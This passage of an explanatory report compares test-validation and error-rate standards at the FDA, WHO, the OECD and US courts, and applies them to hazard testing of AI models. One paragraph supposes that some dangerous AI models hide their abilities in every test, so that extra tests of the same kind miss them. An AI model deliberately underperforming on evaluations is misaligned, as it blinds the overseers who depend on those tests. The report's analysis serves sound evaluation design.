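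*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. The stricter threshold reduces false claims that a model has an effect, but in a trial that tests for a hazard, it also makes a real effect easier to miss unless the trial is larger. If failure to find an effect counts as grounds for release, the stricter threshold favours the developer.

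The trial ran from June to August 2025 and used models available then, with their safety classifiers switched off. It cannot establish how much later models help. Many participants had trouble getting accurate answers about molecular cloning, a problem that more capable models or more experienced users might overcome.

### Early warning as models improve

Developers therefore need to repeat tests and make them harder as models improve. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) analyzes mathematically how this affects the chance of noticing that a model has crossed a danger threshold. The paper places capabilities on a single scale of danger and assigns the tests a detection rate at each level. A model's measured danger is the highest level at which any test detects a capability. The chance of missing a crossing is *e*^(−*R*), where *R* is the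 sum of the detection rates between the threshold and the model's true level.

In one example, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the danger threshold is at 5. With a detection rate of 0.5 per level, the chance of still not having detected that models crossed the threshold by the time they reach level 10 is *e*^(−2.5), or about 8%. If the rate falls to 0.1 above level 6 because nobody has built harder tests, the chance rises to *e*^(−0.9), or about 41%. Quadrupling the detection rate up to level 6 would bring it back to about 9%. But if the danger threshold is well above level 6, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80%, however good the easier tests are.

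If evaluators put all their effort into the hardest tests, they would have little warning as AI models approached the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend a balance between tests near the current level of ability and tests for more severe dangers. Their numbers are illustrative, and their mathematical model assumes that tests never raise false alarms and that all dangers fit on one scale. To plan real tests with it, evaluators would need to know how often tests detect abilities that no available AI model may yet have.

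## Requiring more than one test, and approving on provisional evidence

A decider can also require several tests and combine their verdicts by a fixed rule. A series rule calls a case positive only if every test is positive. A parallel rule calls it positive if any test is. For two tests that err independently, the combined error rates are:

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Series (all positive) | *Se*₁ × *Se*₂ | 1 − (1 − *Sp*₁) × (1 − *Sp*₂) |
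| Parallel (any positive) | 1 − (1 − *Se*₁) × (1 − *Se*₂) | *Sp*₁ × *Sp*₂ |

Each additional test adds another factor to the products. As with composite reference standards, a series rule reduces false positives and a parallel rule reduces misses. An AI developer that releases a model only if all ten of its hazard tests come back clean is using a parallel rule, because one positive result is enough to block release.

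### Diagnosing HIV and screening blood

The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends three consecutive reactive (positive) results, each from a different test, before a clinic tells someone they have HIV. It expects each test to have a sensitivity of at least 99% and a specificity of at least 98%. The table shows results for 100,000 people, 1% of whom are infected, assuming the tests err independently.

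| Reactive results so far | Infected people | Uninfected people | Chance that a person is infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| One | 990 | 1,980 | 33% |
| Two | 980 | 40 | 96% |
| Three | 970 | 1 | 99.9% |

Each reactive result multiplies the odds of infection by 49.5. Two in three people with one reactive result are uninfected. If a clinic stopped testing after two reactive results, about 4% of its positive diagnoses would be wrong. WHO used to accept two reactive results in countries where at least 5% of the people tested were infected. At a 5% base rate, two reactive results give a predictive value of 99.2%. As treatment programmes reached more people, a smaller share of the people tested had an undiagnosed infection, and in 2019 WHO advised countries to require three reactive results.

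The series rule needs about 104,000 tests for the 100,000 people instead of 300,000, because only people with a reactive result take the next test. But 30 of the 1,000 infected people do not get three reactive results. WHO's strategy reduces this harm. Someone who reacts to the first two tests but not the third gets an inconclusive result and returns after 14 days. The ten infected people whom the first test misses are not asked to return, so clinics should use their most sensitive test first.

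Blood services apply the opposite rule to the same kind of test and block a donation after one reactive result. Discarding a clean donation wastes some blood, while transfusing an infected one can give the recipient HIV. If a service ran two tests on every donation and discarded any that reacted to either, it would miss 1 infected donation in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, but it would discard about 4% of clean donations instead of 2%. The donor still needs the full series of tests before anyone makes a diagnosis.

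### Errors with a shared cause

Like the simplest latent class models, these calculations assume that the tests err independently. Suppose that 0.5% of uninfected people carry an antibody that makes every HIV test react. Each test still has a specificity of 98%, so a study of any single test would not reveal the problem. But 495 of the 99,000 uninfected people will react to every test. After two reactive results, the chance of infection is 65% instead of 96%. After three, it is 66% instead of 99.9%, so the third test adds almost nothing. WHO therefore tells countries to choose tests that do not share false reactions.

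Requiring a model to pass several tests helps less when the tests miss dangerous models for the same reason. If five hazard tests each miss 20% of dangerous AI models independently, only about 1 dangerous model in 3,000 passes all five. But if 5% of dangerous models hide their abilities in every test, at least 1 in 20 dangerous models passes all five, and adding more tests of the same kind will not catch the ones that hide their abilities.

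### Why FDA asked for two trials

US law requires a drug's maker to show "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The FDA long interpreted this as requiring two trials, each showing a benefit. This series rule reduces false acceptances because a positive result in a drug trial favours release. In hazard testing, where a positive result counts against release, a series rule reduces false rejections instead.

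At the FDA's usual 2.5% limit on false positives, an inert drug has a 0.0625% chance (0.025 × 0.025) of passing two independent trials. Requiring the second trial therefore reduces false positives from 250 to about 6 per 10,000 inert drugs.

This figure holds only if the company runs exactly two trials. If it ran four and could submit only the best two, an inert drug's chance of passing would rise to about 36 in 10,000. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for drug companies, asks reviewers to consider all relevant trials. A sound trial that rules out any meaningful benefit can cast doubt on trials that found a benefit.

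A regulator that requires a second trial also rejects more drugs that work. Suppose that 30% of the drugs entering final trials are effective and that each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a real effect (its power). Of 1,000 candidates, a regulator requiring one successful trial would approve 270 effective drugs and 17.5 ineffective ones. If it required two, it would approve 243 effective drugs and fewer than one ineffective drug. The share of approved drugs that are ineffective falls from 6.1% to 0.2%, while the share of effective drugs rejected rises from 10% to 19%.

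In this example, the second trial prevents about 17 approvals of ineffective drugs but causes 27 effective drugs to be rejected. Even if the trial were free, it would be worthwhile only if approving an ineffective drug were at least 1.6 times as harmful as rejecting an effective one. The next table shows how much this ratio depends on the quality of the candidate drugs.

| Share of candidates that work | Ineffective share of approvals, one trial | Ineffective share of approvals, two trials | Harm ratio at which the second trial breaks even |
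|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% | 0.4 |
| 30% | 6.1% | 0.2% | 1.6 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 0.05% | 5.5 |

A single large trial can protect against chance as well as two trials do, if the company pools the patients from both and FDA demands a result that an inert drug would produce only 0.0625% of the time. The large trial misses only about 9% of effective drugs, because an effective drug has to succeed once instead of twice. But it needs about as many patients as the two trials together, so it saves little money.

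It also gives less protection against bias. Suppose that in 2% of drug programmes a flaw in the trial design makes an inert drug look effective. For example, patients might guess from a side effect that they are taking the real drug and try harder on a walking test. One trial then passes about 445 of every 10,000 inert drugs. Repeating the same design passes 206, far more than the 6 expected from independent trials. A second trial with a different design, equally prone to flaws but not to the same ones, would reduce the number to about 20. In its draft, FDA likewise warns that exact replications can share a bias and that two trials with different designs may be more persuasive.

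### The move to one trial

In February 2026, Prasad and Makary announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the FDA would by default require one sound trial, which would support most approvals when combined with confirmatory evidence. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad directed its centre for vaccines and other biological products. Confirmatory evidence could include laboratory work on how the drug acts, animal studies, data from a related disease or results from similar drugs. The FDA could still ask for a second trial if the drug's mechanism was vague, or if the first trial had measured only a short-term or indirect outcome or had some other weakness.

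Prasad and Makary mainly argued that the two-trial rule suited a time when companies tested substances with little idea of whether they would work. Researchers now often know which molecule a drug acts on and can check that it does so in patients. In the terms of the table, candidates have improved, so a second trial prevents fewer mistakes and rejects more good drugs. They put the cost of one major trial at $30 million to $150 million and hoped that cheaper development would weaken the case for high drug prices. They also argued that a second trial cannot fix a bad design and that reviewers could examine a single trial more closely. The point about bad designs holds if the second trial repeats the first, but not if it is designed to avoid the first one's weaknesses.

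The change was smaller than it sounded, because Congress had explicitly allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997. STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs* cites an analysis in which more than half of the drugs approved in 2020 relied on a single main trial. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* puts the 2024 figure at 66% for new molecular entities, which are drugs whose active ingredient FDA had not approved before. Robert Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 approvals were most often based on one study. He worried that the evidence had become weaker, but the number of studies alone cannot show this, because one large trial may be more informative than two small ones.

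Former officials objected to both the policy and the way FDA announced it. Richard Pazdur, who had led FDA's cancer centre and briefly its main drug centre, said both had contributed to his decision to leave, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asked who had been consulted, what data supported the change, and whether other countries would lower their standards too. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, was more sympathetic and considered the factors Prasad and Makary listed reasonable. He said many of the large heart trials he had worked on had each essentially met the two-trial statistical standard on its own, but he worried that a short journal article could not settle the details.

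Harpreet Singh, a former FDA division director, objected in BioSpace that drugs for diabetes or high cholesterol go to very large populations, and that even one big trial may not reveal all their benefits and risks. This objection concerns safety as much as effectiveness, and the calculation of 250 against 6 in 10,000 does not measure safety. The newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills noted that Prasad and Makary had predicted a surge in drug development without citing evidence.

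### How much confirmatory evidence is enough

If a trial has 90% power and a 2.5% false-positive rate, a positive result is 36 times as likely for an effective drug as for an ineffective one, a likelihood ratio of 36. If 30% of candidates work, one positive trial raises the probability that a drug is effective to 94%, and a second raises it to 99.8%. The confirmatory evidence would also need a likelihood ratio of 36 to replace the second trial fully. With a ratio of 5, it would raise the probability from 94% to only 98.7%.

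FDA's June 2026 draft guidance describes two ways to rely on one trial. In the first, a company combines an ordinary sound trial with strong confirmatory evidence, generally from other controlled trials. These might have tested the same drug at a different stage of the same cancer, or tested approved drugs that work the same way. Such trials could plausibly provide much of the information that a second trial would.

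The second way, for companies without strong confirmatory evidence, requires a "highly persuasive" trial. FDA expects such a trial to measure something that matters to patients, such as death or irreversible harm, at several sites and with few missing data. The results should also be consistent across secondary outcomes and important groups of patients. The early research that justified running the trial may then be enough as confirmatory evidence. This risks counting the same evidence twice. If early research is the reason to expect 30% of candidates to work, the calculation already includes it, so it cannot raise the 94% any further.

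FDA's draft partly addresses this by linking the required strength of the trial to the drug's prospects. If only 5% of similar candidates work, about 35% of positive results would be wrong at the usual 2.5% false-positive rate. Keeping that share at 6.1% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.3%. The draft warns that the usual rate may not be strict enough when the disease or the drug is poorly understood, but gives no numbers for how much stricter it should be.

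Lawyers disagree about whether FDA's revised draft guidance makes one trial the default. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) reads it that way and suggests that FDA may now have to justify asking for a second. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* finds no explicit default and expects review divisions to keep wide discretion. The second reading fits the text better, because the draft treats one trial as a routine option but also lists reasons for a second, such as a trial population that does not represent the intended patients.

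By the time FDA published the draft, Prasad and Makary had both left. BioSpace's *FDA disavows Makary, Prasad’s papers as lawmaker blasts ‘shoot-from-the-hip’ policymaking* reports that Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, told Congress in a letter that two of their earlier articles did not set FDA policy. The letter did not address the one-trial article, and in May FDA had said that Makary's reforms would continue. Public comment on the draft closed on 22 September 2026. FDA's formal position is still its 1998 guidance, which allows approval on one trial in some circumstances and will remain in place until FDA issues a final version of the draft. Diamantas was still acting commissioner in November, according to Legal 500's *FDA Signals A “Fit-for-Purpose” Era For Rare Disease Developers* (2026), and FDA was still taking comments on a separate framework for rare diseases.

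### Error rates that depend on the disease

A fixed 2.5% limit on false positives is the same for a fatal cancer drug as for a mild rash drug, although the harms of wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting a drug are very different in the two cases. The next table shows the false-positive rate that minimises expected harm at three ratios of harm between the two errors. It assumes that 30% of candidates work and that the trial is sized to give 90% power at the 2.5% level.

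| Harm of approving an ineffective drug, compared with rejecting an effective one | Best false-positive rate | Effective drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 12% | 2% |
| Equal | 3.0% | 9% |
| Ten times | 0.5% | 26% |

The usual false-positive rate of 2.5% is best when approving an ineffective drug is about 1.3 times as harmful as rejecting an effective one. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, did a fuller calculation for 25 of the most lethal diseases in the United States, using data on the burden of each disease to estimate how harmful each error would be. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment, the best rate was between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than the FDA's usual 2.5%.

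With the trial and candidates in the table, a rate near 25% would mean that more than a third of approved drugs were ineffective. Dying patients might accept those odds, but insurers would pay for many useless treatments, and doctors would find it harder to tell which drugs work. The result therefore depends on whose losses the calculation includes.

In its draft, FDA accepts the principle but does not adopt a formula. It allows a rate above 2.5% in some cases, depending on how severe and rare the disease is, whether other treatments exist, and how large a trial is feasible. The company must justify the rate and agree on it with FDA before the trial.

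The draft also allows Bayesian analysis. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, a separate FDA draft from January 2026, covers this approach. A Bayesian trial starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the drug's effect based on earlier evidence, and updates it with the results. The trial can succeed if the updated probability of a benefit exceeds a set level. The choice of prior can decide the outcome. In a simplified example, suppose the required level is 95% and a trial gives a positive result with a likelihood ratio of 36. That result raises a 30% starting chance that the drug works to 94%, which is too low, but raises a 50% starting chance to 97%, which is enough. FDA therefore wants companies to agree on both the prior and the criterion for success during trial design.

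### Approving now and confirming later

Accelerated approval, which FDA introduced in 1992, lets a company provide some of the evidence after its drug is approved. The company first shows that the drug improves a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. The surrogate must be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. FDA can then approve the drug while the company runs a confirmatory trial, and can withdraw the approval if that trial fails. The first trial must still provide substantial evidence, so the extra uncertainty is mainly about whether the surrogate predicts a benefit.

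Approval on provisional evidence can work well, as it did for the leukaemia drug imatinib. FDA approved imatinib in 2001 because it improved patients' blood counts, and Prasad and Makary point out that its effect was later visible in national death rates. Other surrogate measures have been more controversial, including the reduction in brain plaques on which FDA based its 2021 approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab.

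Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 accelerated approvals for cancer granted from 2013 to 2017, each for more than five years. Confirmatory trials showed longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%). The FDA converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, companies or the FDA withdrew 10 (22%), and 7 (15%) were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years.

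The drugs outside the 43% may still be useful, since some trials were unfinished and others measured tumour growth instead of survival. But at least nine of the 29 converted approvals lacked a demonstrated improvement in survival or quality of life. For those drugs, the confirmatory stage had only added evidence similar to the original surrogate.

Delays in withdrawing drugs that fail their confirmatory trials can cancel the benefit of early approval. Suppose that a drug has a 60% chance of working, that each year of use brings one unit of benefit if it works and one unit of harm if it does not, and that the confirmatory trial takes three years. Approving the drug immediately brings an expected gain of 0.2 units a year, or 0.6 units by the end of the trial. Because there is a 40% chance that the drug does not work, each year of delay in withdrawing it after a failed trial adds an expected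 loss of 0.4 units, so a delay of 18 months cancels the gain.

Real delays have been longer than that. FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large confirmatory trial published in 2019 found no benefit, but FDA did not withdraw the approval until 2023. For cancer drugs, Liu and colleagues found that the median time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 between 2013 and 2023, while the median time to regular approval rose from 1.6 years to 3.6.

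A company that can already sell its drug has less reason to hurry a trial that might end those sales. Patients also have less reason to join, because they can get the drug from a doctor without risking a placebo. In December 2022, Congress authorized FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before accelerated approval, and gave it a faster procedure for withdrawing that approval. FDA's June 2026 draft also states a preference for measuring clinical benefit directly when feasible. Arnold & Porter suggest that this preference could signal a wider change in FDA's attitude to accelerated approval if it stays in the final version.

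## What regulators require before they accept a test

Before a regulator combines tests, or approves a product based on one, it has to decide which tests are good enough to use. It does this through validation, which means studying how repeatable and accurate a test is for a stated purpose. Chemical regulators have written especially detailed rules for this. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 member countries, publishes guidelines for the tests that governments and companies use to check whether a chemical is hazardous. Its *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* (2005), known as Guidance Document 34, explains how a new test can become one of these guidelines.

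### What a validation study has to show

Under Guidance Document 34, a new test must be both reliable and relevant. A reliable test gives the same result when the same laboratory or another one repeats it with the same protocol. A relevant test correctly measures or predicts the effect of interest. A test can be reliable without being relevant, because laboratories can all get the same wrong answer every time.

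| Requirement | What the test's sponsor has to provide | Numerical target in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | The scientific basis, the regulatory need and the intended use | None |
| Protocol | Public instructions, including how to turn readings into verdicts | None |
| Repeatability within a laboratory | Results from repeated runs over time | None; each study sets its own |
| Reproducibility between laboratories | Results from several laboratories on the same chemicals | Three or four laboratories are often enough; each study sets the level of agreement |
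| Accuracy | Results on reference chemicals whose effects are already known | None |
| Limits of use | The kinds of chemical the test cannot handle | None |
| Independent review | An assessment by experts with no stake in the test | None |

The OECD leaves the required level of assurance to be settled case by case. With a statistician's help, the people running a validation study must state at the start how much variation and disagreement they will accept. Regulators then decide for themselves whether the results are good enough.

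The study usually begins with a small trial that includes at least one laboratory other than the developer's, because a test that works well for its developer may do worse elsewhere. In the main study, the laboratories receive coded chemicals so that staff do not know which ones are hazardous. Safety information can come in sealed envelopes, and the laboratory has to return every envelope and explain why it opened any of them.

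The guidance weakens these precautions by letting the study's managers adjust the test's cut-off after seeing the data, provided they document and justify the change. A cut-off chosen to suit one set of chemicals will look more accurate on that set than on new ones, so no one can trust the adjusted test's error rates until they have been measured on new chemicals.

Numerical targets apply when a developer copies a test that OECD has already accepted. OECD can publish performance standards, which list the original's essential features, a minimum set of reference chemicals, and the accuracy and reliability a copy must achieve. OECD's *Performance Standards for Assessment* covers one family of skin allergy tests, and OECD (2023) covers tests for eye irritation. OECD's *Validation Report of the Αlpha-Sens® Test Method Validation Study* (2026) describes a recent candidate, α-Sens, a version of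 an accepted skin allergy test that uses no serum from unborn calves.

Many older animal tests never went through this process. Regulators accepted them because they had long been in use, and some are now the standard against which developers must validate new tests.

The guidance is being revised. Zuang (2023) considered its principles still sound but its process outdated, partly because developers now combine several tests or use computer models. Kovatch (2024), in *Updates to OECD Guidance Document 34*, reported that OECD's national coordinators had adopted a proposal to update it. According to ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*, the update will provide clearer criteria for when a test is ready for validation.

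### Two tests out of three

A skin sensitiser is a chemical that can make people allergic to it, so later contact causes a rash. In the standard mouse test, a laboratory applies the chemical to the animals' ears and measures how much the cells in nearby lymph nodes multiply. A threefold increase over untreated mice counts as positive.

OECD's *Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2021), the first version of Guideline 497, offered fixed combinations of non-animal methods instead. One of them uses three laboratory tests, each covering a different step in the development of an allergy. The cut-offs and borderline ranges below come from OECD's *Supporting document to Test Guideline 497 on Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2026).

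| Test | What it measures | Cut-off | Borderline range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPRA | Share of two protein fragments that reacts with the chemical | 6.38% | 4.95% to 8.32% |
| KeratinoSens | Light from genetically engineered skin cells, relative to untreated cells | 1.5 times | 1.35 to 1.67 times |
| h-CLAT | Two markers on the surface of immune-type cells | 200 for CD54, 150 for CD86 | 157 to 255 for CD54, 122 to 184 for CD86 |

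The chemical counts as a sensitiser if two of the three tests are positive and as a non-sensitiser if two are negative, so the third test is unnecessary when the first two agree.

A reading near a cut-off could easily fall on the other side if the laboratory repeated the test. A group from Germany, Switzerland and industry therefore used data from the original validation studies to calculate a borderline range for each test. Under the default rule, a reading inside that range counts as neither positive nor negative, and a verdict requires two clear results that agree. Suppose a chemical has a DPRA reading of 12%, a KeratinoSens reading of 1.6 and a clearly negative h-CLAT result. The first two readings are above their cut-offs, but the KeratinoSens reading is borderline. That leaves one clear positive and one clear negative, so the result is inconclusive.

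OECD also allows a more cautious alternative where the intended use or regulatory setting calls for it. In this version, a borderline positive counts as positive and only borderline negatives are uncertain, so the same chemical would be a sensitiser.

### Accuracy against mice and people

The table shows how often the two-out-of-three rule agreed with the mouse test and with tests on human volunteers. "All chemicals" means the rule classified every chemical, even when a reading was borderline.

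| Method | Compared with | Number of chemicals | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two out of three, conclusive results only | Mouse test | 134 | 82% | 85% |
| Two out of three, all chemicals | Mouse test | 168 | 74% | 85% |
| Two out of three, conclusive results only | Human data | 55 | 89% | 88% |
| Two out of three, all chemicals | Human data | 65 | 83% | 82% |
| Mouse test | Human data | 56 | 94% | 22% |

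The rule gave no conclusive result for 34 of the 168 chemicals in the mouse comparison, or 20%, though another passage of the supporting document gives the share as up to 17%. The published percentages imply that the 34 were 21 of the 135 sensitisers and 13 of the 33 non-sensitisers. Classifying these chemicals anyway would have given 17 correct results and 17 wrong ones, no better than a coin toss, so the borderline range seems to identify the chemicals on which the tests are uninformative.

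But the 82% sensitivity and 85% specificity exclude chemicals with inconclusive results. Sensitivity is 70% if the inconclusive sensitisers count as misses and 85% if they count as detections. Specificity varies more, from 52% to 91%, depending on how the inconclusive non-sensitisers are counted. A company with a non-sensitising chemical therefore has only about an even chance of a clear negative result, and may have to supply other evidence.

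The three tests also tend to miss the same chemicals. When every result had to be classed as positive or negative, the tests individually caught 70%, 71% and 81% of the chemicals that the mouse test identified as sensitisers. If their misses were independent, the two-out-of-three rule would have caught about 83%, but it caught 74%.

Some of these shared misses may be errors by the mouse test. The laboratory tests missed more sensitisers among chemicals that dissolve much better in fat than in water. Most of the missed chemicals had damaged or killed the cells, so they must have reached them, even though the cells live in a watery solution. Most of the mouse test's false alarms, judged against human data, also involved these fat-soluble chemicals. This supports the idea that the mouse test wrongly labelled some of the missed chemicals as sensitisers, but the human data include only 12 such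 fat-soluble chemicals, too few for OECD to draw a firm conclusion.

Other misses are probably real. Some chemicals cause allergies only after air or the body's metabolism has changed them, and most laboratory tests reproduce little or none of that metabolism. Of 29 chemicals suspected of acting this way, all positive in mice, the rule detected 19, missed 4 and was inconclusive for 6. Validation has to cover a test's limits as well as its average accuracy because users need to know about such weaknesses.

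The comparison with human data is more relevant, but the evidence is limited. OECD's experts collected 2,277 results from tests on volunteers, and about 73% of the usable ones did not show whether a chemical was a sensitiser, mainly because researchers had usually tried only one dose. The experts could classify 66 chemicals, of which 11 were non-sensitisers. The mouse test correctly cleared two of nine non-sensitisers (22%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 55%), and the "two out of three" method cleared seven of eight (88%, with an interval of about 53% to 98%). The new method probably raises fewer false alarms than the mouse test, but the samples are too small to estimate precisely how many fewer.

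The choice of chemicals can also change how accurate a test appears. Lhasa Limited's *Generation of novel in chemico in vitro skin sensitisation data* (2023), a preliminary study by a software company, found that several combined methods agreed with the mouse test on 75% to 83% of chemicals but with human data on only 37% to 67%. The sample was small, and the company warned against firm conclusions.

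### How closely a new test can match an old one

Regulators who validate a new test against an old one have to allow for the old test's inconsistency. Suppose the old test always gives the same result for 80 of 100 chemicals, but is equally likely to be positive or negative for the other 20. Two runs of the old test will agree on 90 chemicals on average. No new test can agree with a run of the old one on more than 90 on average, because 20 of the old test's results are random. Even a perfect test would almost always fail a requirement of 95% agreement.

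A perfectly consistent new test can agree with an inconsistent old test more often than the old test agrees with itself. If each run of the old test gives a chemical's usual verdict 90% of the time, two runs agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A new test with the same usual verdicts would agree with the old one 82% of the time if it were just as variable, and 90% of the time if it were perfectly consistent. Requiring more than 82% agreement therefore means requiring the new test to be more consistent than the old one.

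Regulators can make closer agreement between a new test and an old one possible by running the old test several times and using the combined result as the reference. OECD's experts combined results where a chemical had several from the mouse test. After excluding poor studies, they found the mouse test's classifications highly reproducible and traced most exceptions to chemicals near a classification boundary. They called this finding preliminary because few chemicals had been tested more than once.

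High agreement with the mouse test may not even be desirable. Two other combinations in Guideline 497 include computer predictions developed partly from animal data. Among conclusive results, they detect 92% and 93% of the chemicals that the mouse test classifies as sensitisers, but each correctly identifies only 44% of the chemicals that are harmless to people. The animal data may have carried some of the mouse test's errors into these combinations. Comparing a new test with any imperfect reference standard can count some of the new test's correct results as errors.

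### COVID-19 antibody tests

OECD's process can take years, but in March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, FDA let companies sell antibody tests without prior review. These blood tests look for antibodies, which are signs of a past infection. Companies had to validate their own tests, notify FDA and disclose that it had not reviewed them. Some falsely claimed FDA approval. By early May, FDA had authorised 12 antibody tests, and more than 200 others were at some stage of its review.

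On 4 May, FDA gave commercial manufacturers 10 business days to apply for emergency authorisation. It also required at least 90% overall sensitivity and 95% overall specificity. The National Cancer Institute, a government research body, began checking tests independently, typically on 30 blood samples with antibodies and 80 without.

A sample of 30 positives and 80 negatives can identify very poor tests but cannot reliably separate an acceptable test from a slightly worse one. If a test must detect at least 27 of the 30 positives to pass, one with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% fails about 35% of the time, while one with a true sensitivity of 80% passes about 12% of the time. A test that correctly identifies 76 of the 80 negatives has an observed specificity of 95%, but its true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 88% to 98%.

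Later in May, FDA listed more than two dozen tests that companies should stop distributing. In June, it revoked its April authorisation of a test made by Chembio because of concerns about the test's accuracy. By early 2021, it had removed 225 tests from its public list, according to Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, who were responsible for diagnostic tests at FDA and called the March policy flawed. The 225 include tests whose makers had withdrawn them or failed to apply in time, so the total does not show how many were inaccurate.

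FDA required antigen tests, which detect proteins from the virus during an infection, to have a sensitivity of at least 80% when compared with a laboratory test for the virus's genetic material.

### What laboratory accreditation checks

Independent evaluation of a test differs from accreditation of the laboratory that runs it. Under the laboratory standard ISO/IEC 17025, assessors check whether staff are competent and impartial, and whether the laboratory calibrates its equipment, keeps proper records and gets results comparable with those of other laboratories. Accreditation covers only the tests on an agreed list. A laboratory has to validate any method it invents or modifies, but for a standard method it generally has to show only that it can perform the method properly.

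An accredited laboratory could therefore run the mouse test without mistakes and still flag seven of the nine chemicals that do not sensitise people. Comparing its results with those of other laboratories would not reveal the problem, because they would tend to flag the same seven. An AI evaluator could likewise follow its procedures perfectly while using a test that does not measure danger.

OECD's Good Laboratory Practice is a set of rules on how laboratories conduct and record studies. Even when a validation study does not follow all of these rules, OECD expects trained staff and complete records, including who did the work and when. These records help reviewers detect errors and fraud, but they cannot show that a test predicts harm. Competence still matters because a careless laboratory can get wrong results from a valid test.

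### Whether there is a universal minimum

The minimum reliability required in these cases differs from test to test. FDA accepted 80% sensitivity for antigen tests and 90% for antibody tests, while WHO expects at least 99% for HIV tests. OECD sets no general figure and instead requires a replacement test to provide data at least as useful as the old test's.

Whether a test's error rates are adequate depends on how the test is used. Suppose 5% of a population has had COVID-19, and everyone takes an antibody test that only just meets FDA's minimum. About 9.25% will test positive, and just under half of those people will have been infected. A person who took the result as proof of immunity could easily be wrong. But a researcher who knows the error rates can work back from the 9.25% to the true 5%, so the test could still be useful for a survey. The researcher needs to know the specificity accurately.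 If it were 98% instead of 95%, the same 9.25% would imply that about 8% had been infected.

The minimum also depends on what people would otherwise use. Suppose infected people are contagious for five days after taking a test and isolate only after a positive result. A laboratory test with 98% sensitivity that takes three days could keep them isolated for at most 39% of their contagious days, on average. An antigen test with 80% sensitivity and an immediate result could keep them isolated for up to 80%. For a hospital that can get a laboratory result within an hour, the antigen test's speed would matter much less.

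Finally, the minimum depends on which error does more harm. A test can be acceptable for clearing a chemical but not for banning it, or the reverse, because clearing requires a test that rarely misses hazards and banning requires one that rarely raises false alarms. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) prefers tests on human cells or tissues for identifying chemicals that do not irritate the eyes, because their negative results carry a high degree of confidence.

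A fixed minimum can still help when a test has one well-defined use. Unlike FDA's March policy, its May 2020 thresholds gave manufacturers of antibody tests a clear target and gave the agency a reason to reject poor tests. But thresholds for antibody tests in a pandemic offer little guidance on how accurate a test for skin allergies should be, and thresholds for either kind of test cannot set the minimum for a hazard that nobody has tested for before.

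## What courts require before they admit a test

US federal courts have no universal minimum for accuracy either. When a party wants to present a test result to a jury, the judge first decides whether the method is reliable enough for the result to be admitted as evidence. If the judge admits it, the other side can still challenge it, and the jury decides how much weight it deserves.

### From general acceptance to error rates

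The older rule comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a murder defendant offered the result of an early lie detector, a blood-pressure test that supposedly showed he was telling the truth. The appeals court in Washington excluded the result because the method had not gained "general acceptance" in its field. A judge applying this rule asks what specialists think of a test and does not need to know how often it is wrong. The rule offers little protection when the only specialists are people who use the method for a living. Some states, including New York and Illinois, still follow it.

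*Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) was about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced the *Frye* rule in federal courts and that judges must examine a method's reliability themselves. It suggested asking whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. The Court called this inquiry flexible and did not set a maximum error rate or require every method to have a measured one.

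### What the offering party has to show

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. Since December 2023, it has said that the party offering the testimony must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not will help the jury, is based on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

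Cruz (2023) points out in *Federal Rule of Evidence 702* that the offering party had always carried this burden. But the Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments* notes that *Daubert* gave the standard of proof only in a footnote. Many courts therefore treated the rule's requirements as questions about how much weight the evidence deserved, and left them to the jury. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts the federal rules, gives this practice as a reason for the amendment.

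"More likely than not" describes how sure the judge must be that the requirements are met. It doesn't mean that a method only has to be right more than half the time. A judge could be 90% sure that a method's error rate is below 2% and still have to decide whether 2% is low enough, because the rule sets no maximum error rate.

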